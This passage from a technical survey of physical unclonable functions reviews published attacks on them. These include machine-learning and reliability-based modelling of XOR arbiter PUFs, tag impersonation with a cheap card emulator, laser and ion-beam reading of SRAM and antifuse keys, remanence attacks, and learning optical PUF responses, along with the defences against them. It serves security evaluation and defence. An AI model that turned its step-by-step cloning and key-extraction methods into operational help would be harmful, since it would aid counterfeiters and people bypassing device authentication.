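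To impersonate a tag, Becker loaded the learned weights and the tag's identification number into a Chameleon, a programmable card emulator that costs less than $25. Its small processor had to answer before the reader timed out, so Becker rounded the weights to five bits. About 20% of the emulator's answers then differed from the test program's predicted answers. Genuine tags had a similar error rate because the manufacturer's stored delays were not very accurate, and the program accepted the emulator as genuine. With 16-bit weights, Becker's model would have been more accurate than the manufacturer's.

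An attacker with a reader or a suitable phone has to come within about 5 centimetres of the tag for a fifth of a second. Becker confirmed that a reader could reach a card inside a wallet in the back pocket of jeans.

The measured speed also helps in judging other designs. At 256 bits every 43 milliseconds, an attacker would need about 16 hours to collect the 350 million pairs needed to model nine XORed arbiters. Becker notes that many security analyses assume fewer than a million pairs, but an attacker with this equipment could realistically collect billions.

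### Learning from unreliable answers

The tag's design was weak, and the known methods were enough to defeat it. Becker also found a way to attack much larger XOR PUFs by measuring which answers change when the same challenge is repeated. An arbiter's answer is unreliable when its two signals finish almost together, so the noise reveals which weighted sums are close to zero.

The attack learns one arbiter at a time:

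1. Send each challenge several times and record how often the answer changes.
2. Guess the weights of a single arbiter and calculate which challenges should produce a near-tie.
3. Measure how well the predicted near-ties correlate with the unreliable answers.
4. Keep the guesses with the highest correlation, vary them at random and repeat from step 2.

This works because one unreliable arbiter is enough to make the XOR output unreliable. Suppose eight arbiters each have near-ties on 5% of challenges. Whenever a particular arbiter has a near-tie, the output is unreliable. On the remaining challenges, the other seven make the output unreliable only 30% of the time. With 32 arbiters, that 30% rises to 80%, which is still distinguishable from 100% with enough data. The other arbiters only add noise to the search, and the program only has to fit one arbiter's weights at a time.

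Different runs of the search find different arbiters, even with the same data. The attacker restarts the search until it has found nearly all of them, and can then learn the last few by ordinary methods. Becker tested this attack on simulated PUFs with 128 stages, using 16 processor cores.

| XORed arbiters | Answers the PUF repeats | Pairs used | Accuracy of the model | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
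| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 97.6% | 1.8 hours |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 95.3% | 3.3 hours |
| 16 | 76.0% | 500,000 | 90.8% | 30.5 hours |
| 32 | 63.7% | 2,000,000 | 83.6% | 60 hours |

The reliability attack needs between about 31,000 and 63,000 challenge-response pairs per arbiter, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of arbiters. Ordinary logistic regression on 128-stage designs had needed 65,000 pairs for four arbiters but 400 million for seven. The reliability attack therefore needs more pairs for small XOR PUFs but far fewer for large ones. In the table, each arbiter receives its own challenge, but the results were similar for up to 16 arbiters when all received the same one.

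To test the attack on real chips, Becker combined the outputs of up to eight tags. For the largest combination, equivalent to 32 XORs, the attack used 400,000 challenge-response pairs and took 13 minutes. The model predicted only 55.6% of the combined answers, barely better than chance, but the tags themselves reproduced only 56.3% of them, so the combined PUF was too unstable for a verifier to use. Stronger evidence for the attack is that it recovered the PUF in each tag with about 87.5% accuracy.

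Making the arbiters more reliable reduces what an attacker can learn from noise. For eight arbiters, the attack needed 300,000 pairs when each arbiter repeated 98% of its answers, and 2.5 million when each repeated 99.8%. A designer would have to reduce the noise tenfold to get that improvement. If the chip does this by repeating each race and taking a majority vote before the XOR, it needs about 160 races per arbiter for every bit. That would be a lot of extra work for the chip to make an attacker collect about eight times as much data, although the greater reliability would also let the designer add more arbiters without making the output unusable.

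### Adding power and timing measurements

An attacker who can measure a chip's power use or timing can learn more than the XOR output. In 2014, Rührmair, Xu and colleagues used such measurements in *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels for Physical Unclonable Functions* to count how many of the parallel arbiters had output a 1. The count doesn't reveal which ones, but it still makes the PUF much easier to learn. A model that is right about one arbiter and wrong about the rest will tend to match the count slightly better than a random guess. It has no such advantage in predicting the XOR, because the XOR can be 0 or 1 whatever a single arbiter outputs.

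In simulation, the number of arbiters that output 1 was easy to measure because each arbiter draws a little extra current when its output changes to 1. On real FPGAs, noise and the current drawn by the rest of the circuit hid this extra current, so the team repeated each measurement many times and compared the distributions of power consumption just before and just after the answer appeared. For the timing attack, they used a test circuit that varied the clock frequency until the circuit could no longer capture the output in time. This showed how long the XOR took for different combinations of inputs.

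With this information, they attacked XOR and Lightweight PUFs with up to 16 arbiters and 512 stages on FPGAs. The work grew polynomially with the size of the PUF, whereas it grew exponentially when they used only the answers. That range included the design with eight arbiters and 512 stages that Rührmair's group had recommended in 2010.

Both attacks need closer access than Becker's, which used only the tag's normal radio interface. They matter more for a component an attacker can buy or borrow and put on a test bench than for one the attacker can only query over a network.

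### New designs and new attacks

Designers responded by hiding the linear structure in more complex circuits. The interpose PUF of 2018 uses two XOR PUFs and inserts the output of one into the challenge of the other. By 2020, attackers had defeated it by modelling its parts in turn. A design that combined different kinds of feed-forward PUF appeared in 2020, and a successful attack followed in 2024. Fei and colleagues, who describe both cases, point out that designs often pass the standard tests for randomness and bias shortly before someone learns to predict them. Those tests check for patterns in the answers, while a modelling attack also uses the challenges that produced them.

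Recent attacks often use neural networks, which can learn a circuit's behaviour without an exact formula for it. For example, *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions* describes successful attacks on large XOR PUFs with 64-bit and 128-bit challenges. Fei and colleagues compare two recent sets of attacks on 64-stage designs by the number of pairs each needed to exceed 90% accuracy:

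| Design | Attacks published in 2024 | Neural-network attacks by Wisiol's group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbiter | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| XOR of 4 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| XOR of 6 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| XOR of 7 | 2,400,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Feed-forward, 1 loop | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Feed-forward, 3 loops | 120,000 | 20,000 |

The XOR figures are not much better than those from 2015, when logistic regression needed 750,000 pairs for six arbiters and 5 million for seven. Newer learning methods have made unfamiliar designs easier to attack, but they haven't made large XOR PUFs much easier to learn from responses alone. The big gains came from measuring something extra, such as reliability or power. A test that gives the attacker only one response to each random challenge will therefore overstate the security of a chip that anyone can query repeatedly.

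### Estimating predictability without an attack

A failed attack may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. Fei and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on a particular attack. They define a game in which an attacker sees the answers to N random challenges and then predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct prediction minus 50%.

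For an arbiter PUF with one known answer, there is a simple formula. The answer to a challenge depends on a list of plus and minus signs, one for each stage. Compare the lists for the old and new challenges, subtract the number of mismatches from the number of matches, and divide by the number of stages to get ρ. In an ideal arbiter PUF, the probability that both challenges have the same answer is

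1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

If 36 of 64 signs match, ρ is 0.125 and the probability is 54%. The same calculation gives 50.3% for an XOR of two independent arbiters and 50.002% for an XOR of four. XOR thus hides nearly everything a single answer would reveal, but a large set of answers can still determine the weights.

An attacker who knows several answers can predict a new one more accurately. In one worked example, a three-stage chip answers +1 to three challenges, and the probability of another +1 on a fourth is a little over 70%. There is no general formula for longer lists of known answers, so Fei and colleagues estimate the attacker's advantage by simulation. They generate at least a million random PUFs of the same design and group those that give identical answers to the N known challenges. An attacker who has seen only those answers can't tell the members of a group apart, so if 90% of a group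 gives the same answer to a new challenge, the attacker can predict that answer with 90% confidence.

The simulations assume ideal PUFs, with independent, normally distributed delays and no noise. Under those conditions, adding stages to an arbiter PUF made it less predictable, but going beyond 32 stages made little further difference. XOR PUFs were less predictable than single arbiters, and adding feed-forward loops reduced predictability further. Beyond five XORed arbiters or three loops, the improvement was small.

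Fei and colleagues also tested the configurable tristate PUF, for which they knew of no successful attack. The challenge determines which of several kinds of circuit the PUF uses, including an arbiter and ring oscillators. The PUF uses its first response to alter the challenge, generates a second response and combines the two with XOR. When one challenge-response pair was known, the simulated responses to other challenges were measurably biased, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the design is not secure.

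That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A slight bias shows that the answers aren't independent, but it isn't enough to impersonate the chip. An attacker who predicts 54% of bits correctly gets about 118 of 256 wrong, far above the limit of 64 in the matching example. The bias is still a concern for the designers, because many small biases may add up to a usable model.

The method is less reliable for estimating how the advantage grows with the number of known pairs, because the groups of simulated PUFs shrink. Ten known pairs split a million simulated PUFs into about a thousand groups of a thousand, but 20 pairs leave only about one PUF per group. Small groups look predictable even if the responses are random. In a group of two, both PUFs would agree by chance on half of all new challenges on average, making those challenges appear perfectly predictable. The published procedure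 discards groups of one but doesn't correct for this effect, so some of the rise in advantage with more pairs may come from the shrinking groups. The results for a single known pair don't have this problem, because each group then contains about half a million PUFs.

The method is better at exposing a poor design early than at certifying a good one. Even an exact calculation would limit what an attacker could achieve with the given answers, but not show how much computing the attack would take. An XOR of eight 64-stage arbiters has only 520 weights, so several thousand answers should contain almost enough information to determine them, yet the best logistic regression needed 50 million. The calculation also leaves out repeated readings and power measurements, and uneven wiring may make real chips more predictable than ideal ones.

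### Defences and their costs

A chip can limit how many challenges it answers. Slowing its responses does little to protect a weak design, since even at one exchange an hour, an attacker could collect enough data in an afternoon to clone Becker's tag. A permanent limit works better, but the count has to be stored in memory that an attacker can't reset. Anyone who can query the chip can also use up the allowance, leaving the owner with a genuine part that no longer authenticates.

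Using each challenge-response pair only once stops replay attacks but not modelling attacks, which predict the responses to unused challenges. It also requires a database of pairs. With 64-bit challenges and 256-bit responses, a thousand pairs take up 40 kilobytes per chip, or 40 gigabytes for a million chips. Every verifier needs access to the database and must know which pairs others have used.

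To block the reliability attack, the chip has to prevent anyone from repeating a challenge. It can do this by adding its own random number, so that neither side controls the final challenge. The verifier then can't look up the answer in a list and usually needs a software model of the PUF. Becker points out that this model is equivalent to a shared secret key, because anyone who has it can impersonate the chip. Every verifier must therefore be trusted, and the scheme loses the advantage of not storing a secret anywhere.

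Hashing the response inside the chip is more thorough. The attacker sees only the hash, which reveals no simple inequality about the delays. Rührmair and colleagues expect this to defeat modelling by anyone who can't probe the chip's internal signals, provided the hash function is secure. But the chip must correct errors in the response before hashing it, as it does when it derives a key. Becker warns that the helper data for error correction can itself reveal which answers are unreliable, which makes the reliability attack possible again.

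Error correction also removes much of a strong PUF's advantage in chip area. By the estimates given earlier, an SRAM PUF's error-correction circuit takes up about 18 times the area of eight arbiters, and the hash needs still more area.

Delvaux, Gu and two colleagues reviewed eight authentication protocols for strong PUFs in 2014 and found so many security and practical problems that they couldn't support using any of them as published. Protocols with enough added protection to make up for the PUF's weaknesses tended to need more resources than the small devices they were meant for could provide.

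A component that has room for error correction and a hash can usually derive a key from a weak PUF and use an ordinary authentication protocol instead. Modelling attacks hardly apply to this design, because no responses leave the chip. An attacker has to read the response or the key inside the chip, or make the chip leak it some other way.

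## Testing against an attacker who can open the chip

A chip that turns its PUF response into a key reveals little to someone who can only send it queries. But anyone who owns the chip can open the package, thin the silicon and measure the circuit while it runs. Laboratories that diagnose faulty chips do this routinely, and several companies sell the equipment.

What the attacker needs depends on how the PUF is used. Reading the start-up pattern of an SRAM PUF is usually enough to impersonate the chip, because anyone with the pattern and the public helper data can compute the key and run the authentication protocol on another processor. A physical clone, a second device altered to give the same responses as the original, takes more work and is mainly useful when the verifier also inspects the part and expects a particular model of chip. A strong PUF has too many responses to read out, so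 the attacker measures the delays that produce them and emulates the chip in software.

### Editing a second chip

In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical clone of an SRAM PUF. They edited the memory of a second chip with a focused ion beam, an instrument that can cut into individual transistors, until the chip gave the same response as the original. Slides for a related paper, *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), show some edits that disconnect a transistor in a memory cell and others that only trim it. Both kinds weaken one side of the cell, so the other side determines its value at power-up. The edited memory remained fully functional.

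The original was the team's own proof of concept, not a commercial PUF, and copying a PUF takes more work when it has more cells. The key generator used as an example in earlier sections reads 1,785 cells. A second chip would match about half of them by chance, so the attacker would have to edit nearly 900, or somewhat fewer if relying on error correction to fix the remaining mismatches.

An attacker might use ageing instead of an ion beam to alter a second chip, since cells become more likely to start at the opposite of the value they store. But a clone would need about half its cells to change, and in the stress test by Santana-Andreo's group, the error rate stayed below 8%. Harsher stress might reverse more cells, but the most strongly biased ones would be the hardest to change. The same drift could help an attacker read a key that a chip has kept in the same SRAM cells for years, because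 those cells will start at the opposite values more often than chance would predict.

### Reading SRAM with a laser

Before editing a clone, the attacker has to learn the original's pattern. Nedospasov and colleagues read it by scanning a laser across the back of the chip. The laser heats one transistor at a time, and the heat produces a tiny voltage where silicon meets metal. This voltage reaches the other half of the cell and slightly changes the current the chip draws only if the transistor is on. A map of the current shows which transistors are on, and so which value each cell holds.

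A single scan read about 500 bytes from one microcontroller, and another read about 900 bytes from a chip made on a finer process. Even 500 bytes is more than twice what the example key generator uses. In a 2014 review, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues showed that on a 180-nanometre MSP430 the laser could no longer resolve the layout of the cells, but their contents were still recognisable.

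The chip must have power during the scan, with its clock stopped and its current low and steady. All three chips were ordinary microcontrollers whose memory the team used as a PUF. Nedospasov and colleagues also halted a security chip, the Infineon SLE66PE, by lowering its supply voltage, then read SRAM in its memory-encryption unit. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes more recent attacks that lower the supply voltage to measure a chip while its signals are static.

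Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without affecting its SRAM response. Supporters of PUFs often assume instead that opening a chip changes its response and so destroys the key. Most of a chip's thickness is silicon beneath the transistors, which plays little part in how they work. Designers also work hard to make an SRAM PUF insensitive to its surroundings, which makes it less likely to react to tampering.

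### Using data left in memory

In *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann describe an attack that doesn't require opening the chip. It applies to devices that read their SRAM as a PUF at start-up, then overwrite it with a known value, such as all ones, and use it as ordinary memory. If the power goes off only briefly, some cells still hold that value at the next start-up, and the device derives its key from a mixture of known bits and true PUF bits.

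The attacker repeats the same query after slightly longer interruptions. Each time, a few more cells return to their natural values, and the device's answer changes. Starting from the known memory contents, the attacker tries possible changes until one would produce the next answer, and repeats this until every cell is in its PUF state.

Oren and colleagues measured the effect in two 65-nanometre test chips. The old data took about 2 milliseconds to disappear, and different cells lost it at different times. However, some cells, about 1% on average and 4.83% at worst, were always between the two states and gave random values. The more such cells there are, the more combinations the attacker has to try.

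For a scheme with a 128-bit key and a simple repetition code, Oren and colleagues estimated that the search would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ computations, or two to three months on one processor, but they didn't run it. An attacker who tried every combination without exploiting the error-correcting code could need up to 2⁶⁴ attempts for a 216-bit response. At the same speed, that would take about 270 years on one processor, or 100 days on a thousand.

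Designers can prevent the attack by giving the PUF its own memory, or by making the chip wait for old data to disappear before it reads the response. Oren and colleagues consider both impractical for tags and small sensors, where the main advantage of an SRAM PUF is that it shares memory. A separate memory is more practical on a larger chip.

### Timing an arbiter PUF by its light

Transistors emit a little near-infrared light when they switch, and this light can escape through the back of the chip. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, Tajik, Dietz and colleagues used it to time the signals in an arbiter PUF to within 6 picoseconds. They put the cost of such a setup at about €30,000.

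Their PUF had eight stages on a 180-nanometre programmable logic chip. They timed both tracks for a challenge of all zeros, then changed one challenge bit at a time to find the effect of each stage. They added these effects to predict the outcome for other challenges. For the challenge 00000111, they predicted a difference of 195 picoseconds between the tracks and measured 199.

The attacker doesn't need to see any responses. Combining several arbiters with XOR offers little protection because the attacker can time each one separately. Each measurement took about 12.5 seconds, so measuring both tracks of eight 64-stage arbiters would take less than four hours, plus the time needed to locate them. The best logistic regression attack on the same design needed 50 million challenge-response pairs.

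The demonstration used a simpler circuit than a real PUF. Its tracks never crossed, and the team calculated the responses from the measured delays instead of using a working arbiter. In a carefully matched custom chip, some delay differences might be too small to measure at a resolution of 6 picoseconds. Each measurement also required repeating the same challenge 50 million times, which a chip could be designed to block.

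In 2015, Ganji, Krämer and colleagues extended the light-emission attack to designs that hide the challenge inside the chip, in *Lattice Basis Reduction Attack against Physically Unclonable Functions*. They used lattice basis reduction, a method from code-breaking, to work out both the hidden challenges and the delay of each stage from many measurements of the total delay along a track. The number of arbiters doesn't limit the attack. But because the light is so faint, the chip presumably still has to repeat each hidden challenge many times.

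### Probing the key itself

An attacker can also ignore the PUF and look for the key the chip derives from it. *No Place to Hide* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2016) did this on a 60-nanometre FPGA with a commercial laser microscope. The voltage in a circuit changes how much laser light it reflects by around one part in 10,000. Repeating the operation many times makes such a small change measurable.

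Their design imitated a scheme in which an FPGA stores an encrypted key and combines it with the PUF's output to decrypt its own configuration. The encrypted key was 10101101, and the value standing in for the PUF's output was 11011011. XORing them gives 01110110, the key an attacker would want. As the design repeatedly restarted, registers holding 1 appeared bright in the images and those holding 0 appeared dark, so the team could read all three values.

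Lohrke and colleagues also measured the frequency of a ring oscillator. An attacker who does this for every oscillator can predict the PUF's responses. Raising the laser power from 60% to 73% shifted the frequency by about 0.15%, but this matters little if the attacker measures all the oscillators in the same way.

A real key is much longer than eight bits, and the team knew where the registers were because it had placed them. An attacker would first have to find them, perhaps by obtaining the design from its supplier. Lohrke and colleagues expect this to be harder for a PUF in the chip's fixed circuitry, which is denser than the configurable logic of an FPGA.

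A laser can also change a circuit. In *Laser Fault Attack on Physically Unclonable Functions*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2015) attacked PUFs on reconfigurable chips by altering the configuration of the PUFs' logic.

### Is a PUF safer than a key in fuses?

Vendors often argue that a PUF is safer than fuses because it holds no key to find when the power is off. Intrinsic ID's *What is a Physical Unclonable Function?* calls the key "invisible" to attackers when the chip is off.

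*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) supports part of this argument. It describes recovering crash data from a severely damaged airbag module with an electron microscope. The module didn't have to work because the data was in EEPROM, which keeps its contents without power.

Antifuses, another common place to keep keys, store a bit by breaking down a thin layer of oxide. Manufacturers have long described them as highly secure. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) used a focused ion beam to read a widely used type in the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Broken and intact oxides differ in brightness under the beam. According to IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), someone with the chip and the necessary equipment could extract the contents within days.

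The simple form of the attack doesn't distinguish between neighbouring rows of memory; IOActive explains that it shows a 1 if either of two adjacent cells holds a 1. A designer could fill the neighbouring row with the opposite values, so that every pair shows a 1. That would stop the simple version, but not an attacker who found a way to tell the two rows apart.

Attackers can also reach stored keys by disrupting the chip's software. *Security through Transparency* reports five attacks on the RP2350's start-up protections, using voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. Some re-enabled debugging ports or ran unauthorised software. Later versions of the chip had stronger defences in the start-up code. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes using light emission and laser faults to re-enable secure debugging on the RP2350, with equipment costing about $250,000.

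An SRAM PUF should resist the antifuse attack because it has no broken oxides for an ion beam to reveal. An oxide-breakdown PUF lacks much of this advantage, as Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues showed with an electron-microscope attack.

The main objection to the vendors' argument is that an attacker who has a working chip can turn it on. The SRAM then contains the response, and the registers contain the key while the chip is using it. Helfmeier and colleagues add that an attacker who wants encrypted software or data can wait for the chip to decrypt it and read the result, without learning the key. An attacker could also expose a PUF key by restoring a debugging port, if software on the chip can read the key.

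A PUF offers the most protection when the attacker has only a dead chip, or can image a chip but not measure it while it runs. If the attacker can measure a running chip, the attack is harder but still possible, because the attacker has to keep the chip working and find the key at the right moment. A PUF also gives every chip a different key, so opening one chip doesn't expose the others, but a manufacturer can get the same benefit by burning a different random key into each chip's fuses.

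The RP2350 attacks all targeted stored secrets, so they don't directly test a commercial PUF. If commercial PUFs had fewer published attacks, that wouldn't prove they are safer, because the RP2350 was the subject of a public hacking challenge, which attracts far more attempts than an ordinary product would receive.

### Do the attacks work on newer chips?

Most of the PUF experiments used processes that were already old. The table compares the attacks that read or measured a chip.

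| Attack | Target | Process | State of the chip | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser heating, Nedospasov and colleagues and Helfmeier and colleagues | SRAM in microcontrollers | About 600, 300 and 180 nm | Open, powered, clock stopped | Full start-up pattern |
| Leftover data, Oren and colleagues | SRAM on test chips | 65 nm | Closed, with the attacker controlling its power | Decay measured, key recovery estimated |
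| Light emission, Tajik and colleagues | 8-stage arbiter PUF | 180 nm | Open and running | Delays for a software model |
| Laser probing, Lohrke and colleagues | Key registers and a ring oscillator on an FPGA | 60 nm | Open and running | 8-bit keys and an oscillator's frequency |
| Ion-beam imaging, Zonenberg and colleagues | Antifuses in a commercial chip | 40 nm | Open, no power needed | Stored bits, with adjacent rows combined |

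Newer chips run at lower voltages, so they emit less light. Lohrke and colleagues note that below 60 nanometres, an attacker has to repeat the operation many more times to collect enough photons.

Laser probing is easier to adapt. Lohrke's laser spot covered about 1 square micrometre, while each block of FPGA logic was about 6 micrometres high, so a block one-sixth that height should still be readable. Special lenses improve the resolution by a factor of two to three, and engineers have used them to probe single transistors on 14-nanometre chips. SRAM cells are packed much more tightly than FPGA logic, so on an advanced processor the registers that hold the key may be an easier target than the PUF cells.

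Some newer memories lie among the wiring layers above the transistors. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) discusses STT-MRAM, which stores bits in a magnetic layer near the middle of a stack. This layer is hard to image without damaging the chip, but an attacker could cut through the stack or remove layers to expose it. Burying the memory makes this attack harder but doesn't protect stored data from someone willing to destroy the chip.

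The laser and light-emission attacks all work from the back of the chip, because wiring covers the front. Some of the newest processes also put power wiring on the back. That metal should block much of the light, and removing it could cut off the power the chip needs during the measurement. None of these experiments used such a chip, so it is unknown how much the wiring would help. Backside wiring also wouldn't stop the ion-beam attack on antifuses, which doesn't need the chip to run.

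*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) still lists ion-beam milling and optical probing as ways to read logic and memory. It predicts that physical attacks will be just as realistic against processors assembled from several smaller chips.

### Countermeasures and their evidence

An ordinary silicon light sensor probably won't detect the laser, because Lohrke's team used infrared light whose photons have too little energy to free electrons in silicon. The team suggested setting registers to random values at each reset, which would make zeros and ones harder to distinguish, and shuffling the order of the key bits. Both need little extra hardware, but the team didn't test them.

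Ring oscillators could act as sensors, since laser light changes their frequency. A chip could spread similar oscillators across its surface and raise an alarm if one's frequency differed from the others'. The measured shift of 0.15% confirms the effect, but a working alarm would also have to ignore ordinary changes in temperature and load. Tajik's *On the Physical Security of Physically Unclonable Functions* presents a prototype sensor for detecting laser probing.

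Covering the back of the chip with an opaque layer is simple, but an attacker can remove the layer. Some proposed designs use light from the chip's own transistors to check that it is still there. *A Structure for Protection of Security-Sensitive ICs against Attacks through Silicon Backside* (Amini, 2021) develops protection for this side of the chip. *Backside Security Shield* (European Patent Office, 2022), a patent, uses the shield itself as a PUF. The chip measures electrical properties of metal on its back and of connections through the silicon, so removing or altering the shield should change the fingerprint. The patent describes how the design is meant to work, but isn't evidence that it withstands an attack.

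The best evidence of resistance is for PUFs made from a protective coating. The chip measures the coating, so damaging it changes the response. According to Lohrke and colleagues, as of 2016 researchers had experimentally verified resistance to fully invasive attacks only for coating and optical PUFs. They had no comparable evidence for the SRAM and delay PUFs used in most products.

A related approach wraps a whole device in a foil whose electrical properties provide the key. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) warns that a fine drill might damage so little of the foil that error correction could still restore the key. For example, if drilling destroyed a tenth of a PUF's cells, about half of the destroyed cells would still give the right value by chance. That would leave errors in about 5% of all cells, and the example key generator can handle 15%. A designer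 therefore has to correct enough errors for the device to work in heat and cold, but not so many that the key can be recovered after an attack. The wire that carries the digitised measurements to the key generator also needs protection, because an attacker who reaches it can copy the measurements before the device detects the tampering.

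## Optical and material fingerprints on packages and boards

An inspector can also identify a part by the texture of its package, particles in a coating or the copper on its circuit board. This works without powering the part, even if its designer didn't plan for it. These external features can also reveal damage that electrical identification does not detect. If someone sands and re-marks a chip, its SRAM still starts up with the enrolled pattern, but the package's original surface is gone.

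Anyone who handles the part can photograph such a mark, so secrecy won't protect it. Its security depends on how hard it is to make a physical copy of the mark or move the original to another part. The verifier must also be sure that the reader is scanning a real object.

### Pappu's scattering token

When a laser shines into clear plastic full of glass beads, the light bounces from bead to bead along many paths. The waves form a speckle pattern, with bright spots where they come out in step and dark spots where they cancel. Moving a few beads changes the lengths of many paths and so changes the whole pattern.

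The token in Pappu's *Physical One-Way Functions* measures 10 by 10 by 2.5 millimetres and uses about a cent's worth of materials. A camera records the speckle, and Gabor filters turn the picture into 2,400 bits. Each filter measures how the brightness varies around one spot, at one scale and in one direction, and the sign of the result can serve as a bit. The filters are largely unaffected by noise in single pixels and changes in overall brightness.

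Pappu read four tokens at 144 positions each, then read them again after ordinary handling. Repeated readings differed in 25% of their bits on average, compared with 50% for unrelated readings. The spread of these differences corresponds to only 233 independent bits.

Pappu's decision rule accepts a reading with up to 41% of its bits wrong. It rejects about 1% of genuine readings and accepts about 0.3% of unrelated ones. Those rates are too high for checking a large shipment. Adding a reading from a second angle raises the number of independent bits to 461, which cuts the chance of false acceptance to about one in 18,000. However, four tokens are too few to show how much a production run would vary.

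The pattern is sensitive to damage and position. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide and 1 millimetre deep changed 46% of the bits, enough for the token to fail. Moving the laser by 60 micrometres, or turning it by a tenth of a degree, produced an entirely new response. That gives each token about 24 billion distinct challenges, but the reader has to reposition the token almost exactly each time. Pappu expected readers to cost between a few dollars and several hundred.

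An attacker could store all 24 billion responses in about 7 terabytes, which fits on one modern disk, but collecting them at ten readings a second would take 75 years.

### Learning to predict the speckle

Copying a token physically would mean placing every bead with an error of less than a micrometre. An attacker could try to predict the responses without copying the token, but Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues, in *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, found no learning method that worked on the 100,000 speckle images they collected from each of three tokens like Pappu's. One attempt to predict single bits was wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that prediction fails partly because each laser position mainly lights its own region of the token, so responses from one region reveal little about another.

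Because precise moving parts are expensive, the team also built a version in which the laser, token and camera stay still. A liquid-crystal panel divides the beam into 225 blocks, and the challenge determines which blocks let light through. This design gives 2²²⁵ possible challenges and very steady readings. It also makes the token's responses learnable, because every challenge is a combination of the same 225 beams.

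In an ordinary, linear material, the electric fields of the beams add up at each camera pixel, and the camera records the square of the total. If bⱼ is 1 when block j is open and 0 when it is closed, the brightness of a pixel is

I = |T₁b₁ + T₂b₂ + … + T_N b_N|²,

where Tⱼ is the field that block j alone produces there. Suppose three blocks produce fields of 3, −1 and 2. An attacker who doesn't know these values can measure the blocks singly and in pairs:

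| Open blocks | Brightness | What the attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | Block 1 contributes 9 |
| 2 | 1 | Block 2 contributes 1 |
| 3 | 4 | Block 3 contributes 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | Together they add 4 − 9 − 1 = −6 |
| 1 and 3 | 25 | Together they add 25 − 9 − 4 = 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Together they add 1 − 1 − 4 = −4 |

The attacker can now predict the brightness with all three blocks open: 9 + 1 + 4 − 6 + 12 − 4 = 16. The true value is (3 − 1 + 2)², which is also 16. Real fields have a phase as well as a size, but the method is the same.

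With 225 blocks, each pixel has 25,425 such numbers. Rührmair and colleagues estimated them by linear regression from 53,701 random challenges. That many challenges take less than half an hour at the 30 milliseconds they allowed for the panel to settle. On 300 new challenges, the predicted images differed from the real ones by 1.23% per pixel, while two readings of the same challenge differed by 0.80%.

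Noise doesn't prevent this kind of attack. *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (Albright, Gelfand and Dixon, 2023) proves that the data and computation the attack needs grow only polynomially with the size of the PUF, even with noisy readings. The proof covers linear and weakly nonlinear materials. It leaves open the case of strongly nonlinear materials, where bright light changes how the material bends light, so the beams no longer simply add. Rührmair's group had earlier named the search for a suitable material as a central open problem.

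*Optimal performance of simple low-cost optical physical unclonable functions* (Akriotou, Bartsokas and colleagues, 2025) has since returned to simple scattering materials and describes its design as resilient to machine learning. A buyer should ask whether such a claim assumes that the attacker can see the raw images, because Rührmair's attack depended on them. A device that keeps the image inside and releases only a hash would block that attack, as it would for an arbiter PUF.

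### Duplicates from the manufacturer

A manufacturer who chooses the internal structure of a token can make it more than once. In *Clones of the Unclonable*, Marakis, Rührmair and colleagues (2022) designed a random arrangement of straight lines inside a cube 15 micrometres on a side, and used a laser to print it 99 times in polymer. They excluded 36 cubes with visible damage. Among the other 63, the bits from two copies differed by 30% on average, compared with 48% for cubes of different designs. The two ranges didn't overlap, so a verifier using Pappu's 41% limit would accept the copies as the original.

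Marakis and colleagues conclude that the copies are equivalent for PUF purposes, but this depends on the device that reads them. Their 30% difference is close to the 25% Pappu measured for a single token after handling. In Rührmair's motorised reader, repeated readings differed by only about 6% when the token stayed in the machine. If a reader for these cubes were equally steady, its owner could set a much lower limit on the accepted difference and reject the copies. Pappu's token has about 74 million times the volume of one of these cubes, and printing at that scale would be far harder.

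An outsider would first have to work out the structure inside a finished cube. The team considers this practically impossible, because cutting damages the polymer and X-ray measurements of its refractive index are off by about 10%.

For component buyers, the danger is a dishonest tag supplier who prints each tag twice and sells the duplicate to a counterfeiter. Buyers can guard against this by specifying a manufacturing process whose outcome nobody can control. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a sensor with up to 100 million scatterers per cubic centimetre, most of them droplets that the maker stirs into another fluid. The mixing is random, so even the maker can't reproduce the result. Duplicates also have honest uses. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) studies how the holders of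 two matching tokens could agree on a secret key.

### Paper and plastic surfaces

*Forgery* (2005), published in *Nature*, reported that almost all paper documents, plastic cards and product packaging carry a unique pattern of microscopic surface imperfections that can serve as a fingerprint. A laser scans a narrow strip, detectors measure the reflected light at four angles, and each bit records whether a point is brighter or dimmer than average. According to Dumé (2005), in *Surfaces have built-in "fingerprints"*, the code takes up 200 to 500 bytes. The scanner still recognised a sheet of paper after the team crumpled it, soaked it, baked it at 180 °C, scribbled on it and scrubbed it with abrasives.

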